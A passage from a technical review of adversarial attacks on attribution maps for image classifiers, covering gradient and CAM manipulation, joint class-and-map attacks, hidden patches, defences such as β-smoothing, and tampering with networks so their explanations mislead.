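Their top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels with the highest scores in the original map. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible. In the four-cell example, with the cells numbered from 1 to 4, the centre would move from 1.33 to 3.67. The targeted attack raises the total score inside a region that the attacker chooses. As a baseline, they also randomly changed each pixel value by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.

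Each attack took 300 signed gradient steps of size 0.5 and clipped the result to the ℓ∞ ball. The three objectives don't keep the predicted class constant, so the algorithm returns the image with the most altered map from among all the steps that kept the original class.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with a pretrained SqueezeNet, a small convolutional classifier. The top-k and mass-centre attacks lowered the rank correlation and the top-1,000-pixel intersection between the original and attacked maps about equally, and far more than random noise did. The mass-centre attack produced the most visible changes. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three maps to attack. The classifier's confidence did not change significantly.

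The targeted attack has no average score, because each image needs its own target region. In one example with $\epsilon = 8$, the network still correctly classified the image as a trailer truck, but the highest attribution scores moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

Random noise had a surprisingly large effect. At $\epsilon = 8$, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three kinds of map. But the noise mainly disturbed small local patches and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so a low top-1,000 intersection can exaggerate the change. The shift in the centre of mass agreed best with the changes people could see.

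Why are the maps so easy to move? Ghorbani and colleagues point to nonlinearity and to the large number of pixels. Let $S$ be the logit and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels, known as the Hessian. For a small perturbation, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$. In a linear model, $H$ is zero and the gradient map is the same for every image. The simplest nonlinear case is $S = q(w^\top x)$, a weighted sum of pixels followed by a curved function $q$. The relative change in each pixel's score is then

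$$\frac{q''(w^\top x)}{q'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top\delta$$

An attacker who sets $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ makes $w^\top\delta$ equal to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and all weights are the same size, that sum is the square root of the number of pixel values. This is 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 388 for a 224 × 224 one, so the same $\epsilon$ makes $w^\top\delta$ about seven times as large for the larger image. Consistent with this, maps for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, were harder to attack in the experiments than maps for ImageNet.

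The toy model can't show how an attack changes the ranking of pixels. The expression above is the same for every pixel, so the perturbation multiplies the whole map by one number, which cancels when the map is divided by its sum. To change the ranking, an attack needs at least two units with different weights, so that it can weaken one and strengthen the other. In the toy model, the same direction, $\mathrm{sign}(w)$, also does the most damage to both the map and the prediction. In deeper networks the most damaging directions for the two differ, and Ghorbani and colleagues describe them as orthogonal in their CIFAR-10 experiment. This would explain how a perturbation can change the map a great deal while the class stays the same.

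They say the attacks don't show that the attribution methods are broken. A gradient map can be correct for both images if the network responds differently to them, so a fragile map isn't necessarily unfaithful. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) makes the related objection that when attribution methods are scored by attacking them, the scores also depend on how robust the classifier is. It proposes comparing maps for images that the model treats as similar.

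### Copying a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map of one image look like the map of another. Let $h(x)$ be the map, $h^t$ the target map and $g(x)$ the network's vector of class outputs. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

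by gradient descent on the pixels of $x_{\text{adv}}$. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second, with weight $\gamma$, keeps all the class outputs close to their original values, which is a stronger demand than keeping the class. The loss contains no limit on the size of the perturbation. They clip the pixels so that the image stays valid, and check afterwards how much it has changed.

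There is a technical obstacle. Most classifiers use ReLU units, whose slope is always 0 or 1, so the gradient map stays constant until some unit switches on or off. Its own derivative is zero almost everywhere, and an attacker who tries to follow it gets no direction to move in. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$$

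The larger $\beta$ is, the closer this comes to ReLU. For most methods, they raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search. They tested the finished image on the original ReLU network, so the attack had to work on the real classifier. Ghorbani and colleagues used the same substitution.

The main experiment used VGG-16 and 100 ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods. Three were the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. The other three were guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back; layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the layers by fixed rules; and pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns on the way back. Each run took the target map from one random image and perturbed another.

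The attack worked for all six methods. For example, the map of a perturbed dog photograph closely matched the map of a cat. Another target was an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated". Dombrowski and colleagues compared the maps with their targets, and the perturbed photographs with the originals, by mean squared error, Pearson correlation, and structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. They plot the results without listing averages, and conclude that both pairs are closely similar on all three measures. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was about 0.001.

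The attack gave comparable results for gradient maps on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, three other widely used classifiers, so the weakness isn't peculiar to VGG-16. The attacker's precise control over the result makes this attack more worrying than one that merely scrambles the map, because a scrambled map may look suspicious.

### Why a small step can turn the gradient

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result geometrically. All images for which the network's output for the winning class equals some constant $c_0$ form a surface in the space of images. Moving a tiny distance along this surface doesn't change the output, so the gradient has no component in that direction. The gradient is therefore perpendicular, or normal, to the surface.

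An attacker who keeps the output fixed has to move along the surface of inputs that share that output. The gradient is normal to this surface, so the gradient map changes direction only if the normal turns. Curvature measures how fast it turns. Moving 0.1 along a circle with a radius of 10 turns the normal by about half a degree, while the same step on a circle with a radius of 0.1 turns it by 57 degrees. A surface in many dimensions can curve by different amounts in different directions, and the attacker benefits most by moving in the direction of greatest curvature.

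In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. The normal is constant on each piece and jumps at the crease, where the curvature is infinite. Take an invented network with two pixels:

$$g(x_1,x_2) = \text{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$$

For example, a model could take a two-pixel image and output the larger of the two values. The images (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) both give an output of 1, but the gradient is (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. Changing each pixel by 0.01 moves all the importance from one pixel to the other.

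Replacing the ReLU with softplus rounds off the crease. With $\beta = 100$, the gradient goes from about (0.73, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.73). With $\beta = 1$, it hardly changes, going from (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025). The two images still have the same output as each other. A smaller $\beta$ rounds the crease more because the second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$.

The theorem that Dombrowski and colleagues prove makes this precise for the normalised gradient $n(x) = \nabla g(x)/\|\nabla g(x)\|$. For two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface,

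$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\,\frac{\tilde C}{c}\, d(p,p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in the region, $d(p,p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface, $\tilde C$ depends only on the network's weights, and $c$ is a lower bound on the length of the gradient. The proof first bounds the Hessian by $\beta\tilde C$. The curvature is the Hessian along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so it is at most $\beta\tilde C/c$. Adding up how much the gradient turns along the path then gives the result.

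The bound has several assumptions:

- The network uses softplus. For ReLU, $\beta$ is infinite and the bound is empty.
- Both images have exactly the same output for the winning class.
- The part of the surface near $p$ is connected.
- The gradient is nowhere shorter than $c$ in that region. A very short gradient can swing round easily, which is why $c$ is in the denominator.

The theorem has two further practical limits. The path along the surface can be much longer than the straight line between the images, so a tiny perturbation doesn't guarantee a tiny $d$. Two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so the bound gives no information once its right-hand side reaches 2, and $\tilde C$ can easily become very large in a deep network because it is a sum of products of weight norms across all the layers. The theorem explains why lowering $\beta$ should help, but it doesn't certify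 the map of a particular photograph.

In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) derive a later bound that doesn't use the surface, so the two images no longer need equal outputs. They show that if the size of the Hessian never exceeds $H^*$, the gradient changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of any path between the images. A straight line is a valid path, so the change is at most $H^*\|\delta\|_2$. A version of the bound covers ReLU networks. The bound also gives a reason to penalise curvature during training, which they do. On CIFAR-10, they found that adding a little Gaussian noise to the images changed the maps considerably but reduced accuracy only mildly, so maps can change even without an attack.

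Curvature is still the standard explanation for how robust gradient maps are. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses it too, but finds that the robustness of maps made from the attention weights of vision transformers depends on the entropy of the attention. This entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its attention over the image.

### Smoothing the explanation

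The theorem suggests a defence that needs no retraining. The user keeps the original ReLU network for predictions and computes the map on a copy that replaces ReLU with softplus at a small $\beta$. Dombrowski and colleagues call this $\beta$-smoothing and report that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well.

Lowering $\beta$ made the maps of manipulated images less like the attacker's target and more like the original maps. This worked for all six methods, although the theorem covers only the gradient. A well-informed attacker could aim at the smoothed map directly, which smoothing makes harder but doesn't rule out. In tests with $\beta = 0.8$, these attacks ended up much further from their targets than attacks on unsmoothed maps, even though the perturbations were as large or larger.

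SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added, has a similar effect. For a network with a single layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that β-smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and a particular noise distribution. For deeper networks, they only observe that the maps look alike. The two methods were about equally robust, but β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

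Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, extend the argument for SmoothGrad to networks of any depth. If the absolute value of the output never exceeds $F$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the SmoothGrad map changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance the input moves, so doubling $\sigma$ reduces the bound to a quarter. They also tested perturbations designed for the plain gradient map on other maps of the same 200 ImageNet images. The perturbations altered integrated gradients considerably and the smoothed maps less. An attacker thus doesn't need to know which unsmoothed map the user will look at.

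The main drawback of β-smoothing is that the map is the gradient of a smoothed copy rather than of the classifier that made the prediction. In the two-pixel network, the original output for the image (1, 0.99) is 1 and depends entirely on the first pixel. The smoothed copy with $\beta = 1$ outputs 1.69 and gives both pixels almost equal weight. One could argue that the smoothed map is the more sensible explanation, since a tiny change would make the second pixel decisive.

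Extreme smoothing makes the map impossible for an attack to move, but also uninformative. As $\beta$ approaches 0 in a fully connected network, the slope of every unit stops depending on the image, so the gradient map becomes the same for all images.

### How much of this applies to CAMs

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call it well documented that manipulation can produce arbitrary maps with negligible changes to the prediction. That is a fair summary for maps based on input gradients, but there is less evidence for CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently. Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues did not include these methods in their main experiments, and Wang and colleagues left them out because they don't work on every architecture.

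The geometric explanation doesn't transfer directly either. A gradient map consists of first derivatives, so the second derivatives determine how fast it changes. A CAM consists of feature values, so the first derivatives do:

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{CAM}_c(i,j) \approx \sum_k w_k^c\, \nabla_x f_k(i,j)^\top \delta$$

In a linear network, no perturbation could change the gradient map, but the CAM would still change with the image. Lowering the curvature therefore does not necessarily protect a CAM. Limiting how strongly the feature maps respond to small changes in the pixels would help more.

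Grad-CAM multiplies feature maps by weights that are gradients. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) points out that these weights have zero derivative with respect to the image almost everywhere, while the feature maps do not. An attacker can therefore change the attribution map through the feature maps without first replacing ReLU.

The average of a CAM is the logit, so an attack that only lowers the highest scores also lowers the logit and may change the predicted class. To keep the class, the attack has to leave enough of the total score in place or raise scores elsewhere in the map. Gradient maps don't have this constraint, because their sum isn't tied to the logit in this way.

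*SentiNet* (2018), a defence that uses Grad-CAM to find adversarial patches, describes how gradient descent on the pixels can push a Grad-CAM map towards a chosen target. Noise confined to one part of the image only affected the map nearby, so an attacker who wants to move the high scores across the image would have to change pixels both where the scores are and where they should go. In an early test, Selvaraju and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%, and Grad-CAM still located both animals. That perturbation was designed to change the label, so the test provides little evidence about perturbations designed to change the map.

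For Grad-CAM++, there is one published example that clearly meets the same-class condition. In *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, a paper mainly about a training defence, Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019) push the map for a photograph of a yellow-breasted chat towards a chosen target, and ResNet-50 still identifies the bird correctly. This shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

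Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, ran the top-k attack on plain CAMs. They used a network with four convolutional layers, trained on 48 × 48 pictures of German traffic signs. For one "no entry" sign, a perturbation of 0.002 replaced one of the 15 highest cells, and one of 0.07 left only 3 of the 15 in place. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.07 is about 18 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, more than twice the common limit of 8. The attack was also easier than the one defined above, because their algorithm doesn't require the class to stay the same.

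In the same experiment, Gu and colleagues varied $k$ for an image and found that the attack on the CAM needed a larger perturbation when the gap between the $k$-th score and the next one was larger. Similarly, a seed's boundary should be easiest to move where many cells score close to the threshold.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) report the best measurements on larger images in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*. They attacked the CAMs of 200 test images from Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes such as monkey and fish. For a normally trained network, the average Kendall correlation between the maps before and after the attack was 0.85 at a budget of 2/255, 0.67 at 8/255 and 0.62 at 10/255. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the correlation fell to −0.09, but only at a budget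 of 0.3, which makes the changes to the image easy to see.

Singh and colleagues provide figures for gradient-based maps at the same budget of 8/255, also for networks without any defence:

| Map | Images | Kendall correlation after attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | Singh and colleagues |
| Integrated gradients | CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | Singh and colleagues |
| Integrated gradients | flowers | 0.56 | Singh and colleagues |
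| Integrated gradients | German traffic signs | 0.76 | Singh and colleagues |
| CAM | Restricted ImageNet | 0.67 | Boopathy and colleagues |

The CAM changed much less than the plain gradient map, plausibly because it has few cells and each summarises a large area of the image. But the networks and images differ, and the results for integrated gradients show that the choice of dataset alone can shift the correlation by more than 0.2. Boopathy and colleagues also describe the attack as aiming to move the map for the true class, so some of the perturbed images may have changed class. If so, the correlation would probably be higher if the predicted class had to stay the same.

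A correlation of 0.67 means that about 84% of pixel pairs kept their order, ignoring ties. This makes a complete reversal like the one in the four-cell example look unlikely for a typical photograph at that budget, but it doesn't show how much a seed would change. As a rough conversion, if the 15 highest cells in Gu and colleagues' traffic sign example were the seed, keeping 3 of them would give an IoU of 3/27, or 0.11, between the old seed and the new one. Real seeds cover far more than 15 of the 576 cells in such a map, and neighbouring cells can replace many of the highest cells in a larger region without moving the region off the object.

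## Changing the predicted class while the map looks normal

An attacker can also make the network output the wrong class while leaving its map mostly unchanged. This helps the attacker, because a reviewer who saw high scores outside the object could notice something was wrong without checking the class.

### What ordinary attacks do to the maps

An ordinary attack is designed only to change the predicted class, but it also changes the maps. Software normally displays the map for the predicted class, so a user sees the true class's map for the original image and the wrong class's map for the perturbed one.

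In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) drew Grad-CAM maps of the true class and the wrong class for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Pixel Attack, which changes a few pixels strongly, barely affected the true class's map, while the wrong class's map moved towards the altered pixels or away from them. PGD, which changes all pixels slightly, strongly distorted the true class's map and moved the wrong class's map onto the region where the true class's map had been. The map displayed for the predicted class therefore stayed roughly where it was, although PGD was not designed to do that. The paper shows example images but no averages, and objects in CIFAR-10 pictures tend to fill the frame, which leaves a map little room to move.

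Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, studied larger photographs from ImageNet. They removed the perturbation from one 13 × 13 block of pixels at a time and measured how the logits of the true and wrong classes changed. In one photograph, the perturbation changed the predicted class from Japanese spaniel to bullfrog, and the displayed map moved too. The perturbation on the spaniel's face mainly lowered the "spaniel" logit, while the perturbation elsewhere, where the CAM for "bullfrog" was high, mainly raised the "bullfrog" logit.

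*SentiNet* uses such shifts to detect adversarial patches, small areas of an image that an attacker can change freely. It finds the region behind a prediction with Grad-CAM, subtracts regions that also support other likely classes, and pastes what remains onto clean images. If the network gives most of those images the same class, the region is probably a patch. Across patches and two kinds of tampered network, *SentiNet* caught 96.2% of attacks and correctly passed 95.4% of clean images.

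### Averaging the maps of several classes

When the predicted class may be wrong, it is unclear which class to draw the map for. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, while building a defence that replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image, which often disrupts the perturbation. Most attacks perturb the whole image, while classifiers rely mainly on the object, so it makes sense to replace mostly background pixels. This requires a map that still shows where the object is after an attack.

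Their solution, the robust activation map, is a weighted sum of the CAMs for the $k$ most likely classes:

$$\widehat{M}(i,j) = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \frac{\mathrm{CAM}_{c_r}(i,j)}{2^r}$$

Here $c_r$ is the class that the network ranks in position $r$, and $k$ is 5 for ImageNet. Prakash and colleagues found that attacks tend to change the top class but leave the rest of the top five in place. In 38% of cases, the wrong class had ranked second for the original image. The second-ranked class is often similar to the first, such as "African elephant" for an Indian elephant, so its map probably marks the same animal.

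The top class still has 52% of the total weight, though. If an attacker picks an unrelated class whose map highlights the background, the sum will mostly resemble that map.

In tests by Prakash and colleagues, using the map to choose pixels improved their defence only slightly. Compared with choosing pixels uniformly, it changed the share of misclassified images restored to the right class by between −0.3 and +3.2 percentage points across four attacks.

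Those attacks also took no account of the defence. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed perturbations against pixel deflection and reduced its accuracy to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They could also force a class of their choice 97% of the time. They didn't examine the activation map separately, so the map might still find the object in these images. But the map is a sum of CAMs, so an attacker could optimise against it directly.

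### Attacking the class and the map together

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* introduced an attack called ADV², which does both jobs at once. For an image $x$, the attacker looks for a perturbed image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\; -\log p_t(x') + \lambda\,\|A(x') - A_t\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The first term raises the probability $p_t$ of the attacker's chosen class $t$. The second moves the displayed map $A(x')$ closer to a target map $A_t$, usually the map of the original image. The attack first takes about 400 ordinary PGD steps to change the predicted class, then continues with both terms.

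The four-cell example from the previous section shows why this can work for a CAM. The map for "dog" is (8, 4, 0, 0), with a logit of 3. Suppose the map for "cat" is (0, 0, 2, 2), with a logit of 1. If an attack changes the cat map to (16, 8, 0, 0), its logit rises to 6 and the network outputs "cat". After division by its maximum, the cat map is displayed as (1, 0.5, 0, 0), exactly as the dog map was before the attack. The high scores are still on the dog, and the map doesn't show that they are now evidence for "cat".

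The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, two classifiers and a budget of about 8/255. It covered four kinds of map:

- the simple gradient map
- CAM
- MASK, which searches for a small region whose replacement with noise sharply lowers the class score
- RTS, which trains a second network to produce the map directly

The attack made the classifier predict the chosen class for at least 96% of images in every combination of classifier and map, and for every image when the map was CAM. Average confidence in the wrong class was at least 0.98.

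The table shows how much the displayed map changed on the ResNet-50 classifier. Each number is the average difference per pixel between the original map and the map after the attack, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. Each joint attack was designed to preserve only the kind of map named in its column heading.

| Map that was compared | Ordinary PGD | Joint attack on gradient map | Joint attack on CAM | Joint attack on MASK | Joint attack on RTS |
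|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

For CAM, the joint attack cut the change in the map from 0.22 to 0.05. In a separate test on Grad-CAM, it cut the change from 0.22 to 0.07. After thresholding, the average IoU between the original and attacked maps was above 0.5 for all four methods. It was above 0.62 in a test on a classifier that sorts skin lesions into seven diseases, where a doctor might well look at the map before trusting the diagnosis.

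The attack can also aim for a map other than the original. When the target was a random rectangle or circle, the CAM ended up 0.04 from that shape and 0.50 from the original map, and the attack still changed the class every time. According to the paper, this is possible because each attribution method describes only one aspect of the network's behaviour, which leaves an attacker free to change the rest.

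ADV² needs full access to the network. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) presents a related attack that works without it. The attack starts from perturbations made on other models and refines them with the scores that the target network returns. The CAMs for the attacked images were hard to tell from the originals.

### Using several explanation methods

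*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* concludes from the table that attacks transfer poorly between explanation methods. The table clearly supports this for attacks on the gradient map, which changed the CAM slightly more than ordinary PGD did. Attacks on CAM transferred better, reducing the change in MASK from 0.28 to 0.18 and in RTS from 0.22 to 0.13, more than a third in each case.

One possible defence is to compute several kinds of map and check whether they disagree. The methods often disagree about clean images too, so a user would need to know how much disagreement is normal. An attacker who knows which methods are in use could also add a term for each one to the attack's objective. The paper raises both problems but does not test a solution to either.

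Its experiment with a different detector suggests that the second problem is serious. Feature squeezing compares a network's predictions before and after simplifying an image, for instance by smoothing it. With local smoothing, it detected about 99% of joint attacks on MASK and RTS. When the attacker added a term to keep the prediction the same after smoothing, the detection rate fell to 16.5% for MASK and 3.4% for RTS, and the maps still closely resembled the originals.

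### Checking the maps for both classes

In the four-cell example, the cat map gives the attack away. It used to be on the right, and it is now on the left with much higher scores. Boopathy and colleagues argue that joint attacks look easy because earlier researchers measured the change for only one class. They add up the absolute changes in the maps for the true class $y$ and the wrong class $y'$, and take half the total. If the scores in each map average to the logit, as in a CAM, we can write this as

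$$D = \frac{1}{2Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\big|\mathrm{CAM}_y(x) - \mathrm{CAM}_y(x')\big| + \big|\mathrm{CAM}_{y'}(x) - \mathrm{CAM}_{y'}(x')\big|\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells and each difference is taken at cell $(i,j)$. They prove that any successful attack must satisfy

$$D \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the logit for class $y$. The proof is short. The average absolute change in a map is at least as large as the change in its average, which is the logit. To change the prediction, the attacker has to close the original gap between the two logits by lowering one, raising the other, or both. The two maps must therefore change by at least that gap in total, and $D$ is half the total.

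In the example, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2, so $D$ must be at least 1. The attack does not change the dog map and changes the cat map by an average of (16 + 8 + 2 + 2)/4 = 7, which gives $D$ = 3.5.

Boopathy and colleagues tried to make this measure as small as possible on a photograph of a monkey while changing the predicted class to "fish". A larger pixel budget hardly helped them reduce it, though it did make single-class measures easier to reduce.

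The bound is a poor detector by itself, because $D$ compares the attacked image with the original, which a person checking a suspicious image doesn't have. The bound also applies only to raw maps. If the dog map shrank to (4, 2, 0, 0) and the cat map grew to (0, 0, 4, 4), the prediction would change to "cat", but neither map would look different after division by its maximum. The displayed map would still move to the right, because it would now be the cat map.

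The measure is more useful in training. Boopathy and colleagues search for perturbations that change the maps a lot and penalise the classifier for those changes. A defender can't know which wrong class an attacker will choose, so they weight the other classes by their predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-10, they then tested the classifiers with an ordinary PGD attack at 8/255:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
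|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.5% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 72.0% | 17.0% |
| Penalty on the true class's map only | 68.5% | 6.5% |
| Penalty on the maps of all classes | 73.5% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training here means training on images that PGD has perturbed to cause errors. At 4/255 it did as well as the penalty on all classes, so the penalty's advantage appears only for larger perturbations. The penalty did poorly when applied to the true class alone, which supports the argument that the other classes' maps matter.

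*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* trains for almost the opposite result, leaving the classifier unchanged and training the RTS network to produce a different map whenever a joint attack changes the class. After this training, the attack could no longer keep the map close to the original, while maps for clean images stayed almost the same. The changed map gives a reviewer a warning, but the classifier is no harder to fool. The method also can't be applied directly to CAM, which has no separate network to train.

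### Patches that Grad-CAM does not highlight

When a perturbation covers the whole image, it is hard to say what a correct map should highlight. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, avoid this by letting the attacker change only a square in one corner that covers 8.2% of the image. Any change in the prediction must come from the square, so they argue that a reliable map should highlight it.

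Their objective adds a term that raises the probability of a randomly chosen wrong class and another that penalises the share of that class's Grad-CAM scores inside the square. In a uniform map, that share would be 8.2%.

| Network | Patch | Reached the chosen class | Share of Grad-CAM scores on the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | ordinary | 99.98% | 76.3% |
| VGG-19 | hidden | 77.9% | 6.8% |
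| ResNet-34 | ordinary | 100.0% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34 | hidden | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | ordinary | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | hidden | 93.6% | 5.3% |

Hiding the patch from the map made it less reliable at changing the prediction, especially on VGG-19. A reviewer might also notice a corner of the map with unusually low scores. Subramanya and colleagues then tested a patch that encouraged high scores in the opposite corner, which made the map more even. This patch changed the prediction to its target class 83.5% of the time, and its area contained 15% of the map's scores.

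A patch in the corner can determine the prediction without showing up in the map because each cell in the last layer depends on a large area of the image, so the patch can affect cells well outside the corner. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 use global average pooling, so the wrong class's logit is the average of its last-layer map. If the cells over the patch have low scores, the evidence must be in other cells. Grad-CAM may then correctly show where the scores are in the feature maps, but it does not show which pixels mattered, as people usually assume it does.

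GAIN, a classifier trained to match its Grad-CAM maps to human-drawn masks, was just as easy to fool on VOC. The hidden patch made it predict the target class in 94.7% of cases, and the patch area held 3.2% of the map's scores. An ordinary patch succeeded in 94.3% of cases, but its area held 37.9% of the scores.

Subramanya and colleagues also checked these patches with a method that slides a small black box over the image and records how much the class score drops. The patch's share fell from 80.4% to 31.6%. They describe this as successful transfer, but 31.6% is still nearly four times the patch's share of the image area, so a careful reviewer would have a good chance of spotting the patch.

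A patch can also work on images that the attacker has never seen. One patch was trained for each of the 20 VOC classes and tested on new images. On average, the hidden patches made the model predict their target class about 94% of the time, while the patch area held 0.9% of the total Grad-CAM score. The main exception was "cow", with a success rate of 34%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *SentiNet* that patches with scores low enough to escape detection stop working on most images. The networks differ, and having only 20 classes may make it easier to hide a patch. Subramanya and colleagues didn't test their patches against *SentiNet*.

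### One perturbation for every image

Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, looked for a single faint perturbation that changes the class of most images while preserving their maps. They train a network to turn random noise into such a perturbation, using the objective

$$\max\{L_{\text{class}},\,\delta\} + \lambda\,\|A(x') - A(x)\|_2$$

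$L_{\text{class}}$ is small when the perturbation fools the classifier. Once this loss falls below the threshold $\delta$, lowering it further brings no benefit, so training mainly changes the maps. The default ℓ2 budget of 2,000 equals a change of about 5 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale.

The results below are for DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. The baseline is GUAP, a universal attack that also uses a generator network but does not take the maps into account.

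| Map | Images fooled, GUAP | Images fooled, joint attack | Map IoU, GUAP | Map IoU, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 77.0% | 76.6% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.0% | 77.5% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| RTS | 77.0% | 77.3% | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The joint attack preserved the maps better while fooling at least as many images, but the gains for CAM and Grad-CAM were small. On chest X-rays, the IoU for CAM rose from 0.46 to 0.54. The 0.59 for GUAP may matter more. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* counts a map as plausible if its IoU with the original exceeds 0.5, and by that standard the average CAM was already plausible under an attack not designed to preserve it.

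### When the class is already known

In WSSS, the image labels determine which maps are computed. For a photograph labelled "dog", the pipeline builds the seed from the dog map even if an attack has made the classifier predict "cat", so it doesn't need to average over the top five classes. The perturbation damages the seed only if it changes the dog map.

Some evidence comes from Subramanya and colleagues, who perturbed whole ImageNet photographs at 8/255 and drew Grad-CAM maps for the original class. An ordinary PGD attack raised the localisation error of the resulting boxes only from 66.7% to 67.7%, while an attack that also changed the map raised it to 76.0%. Localisation error is a coarse measure here, because it was already two thirds before the attack and a box can stay in place while the region inside it changes.

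Joint attacks are also not especially good at damaging seeds. ADV² controls the map for the wrong class, so its effect on the dog map is largely incidental. With the sigmoid outputs that WSSS classifiers usually have, an attack could even raise the "cat" score without lowering the "dog" score.

The labels also provide a simple check. If the classifier gives "dog" a low score in an image labelled "dog", or gives a high score to a class that isn't among the image's labels, someone can set the image aside without looking at any map. An attribution attack passes this check because it changes the map the pipeline will use while keeping the predicted class the same.

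## Altering the network so that its maps mislead, and explaining logit differences as a defence

The attacks in the last two sections change the image, but someone who controls the network can alter the network itself so that ordinary photographs produce misleading maps. A supplier has a motive to do this when other people use the maps to check the network. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. The developer leaves the bias in place but fine-tunes the model until its explanations no longer reveal it, then submits the model to a regulator. The model's accuracy hardly changes, so testing the predictions alone would not expose the manipulation.

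### An extra feature map

Viering, Wang and colleagues altered VGG-16 by hand, without retraining it, in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019). The network's last convolutional layer outputs 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. The researchers added one more, containing the picture they wanted Grad-CAM to display. The extra map dominates the Grad-CAM sum if its values and its average gradient are both much larger than those of the other feature maps. The difficulty is giving it a large gradient without changing the logits.

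The simplest solution is to adjust the next layer's bias. If the extra map contains the same picture for every photograph, it always adds the same amount to that layer, so Viering and colleagues subtract that amount from the bias to keep the logits the same. The gradient is still large, because it measures how much the logit would change if the extra map changed. They used this method to make Grad-CAM display a uniform map, or a smiley face, for every photograph.

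A user would soon notice that all the maps were identical. In a third version, a small random network computes the extra map from the photograph, so the map varies from image to image but has nothing to do with the prediction. A fixed bias can't cancel a varying map. Viering and colleagues therefore disconnect the extra map from the next layer and add the same function of its values $v_i$ to every logit:

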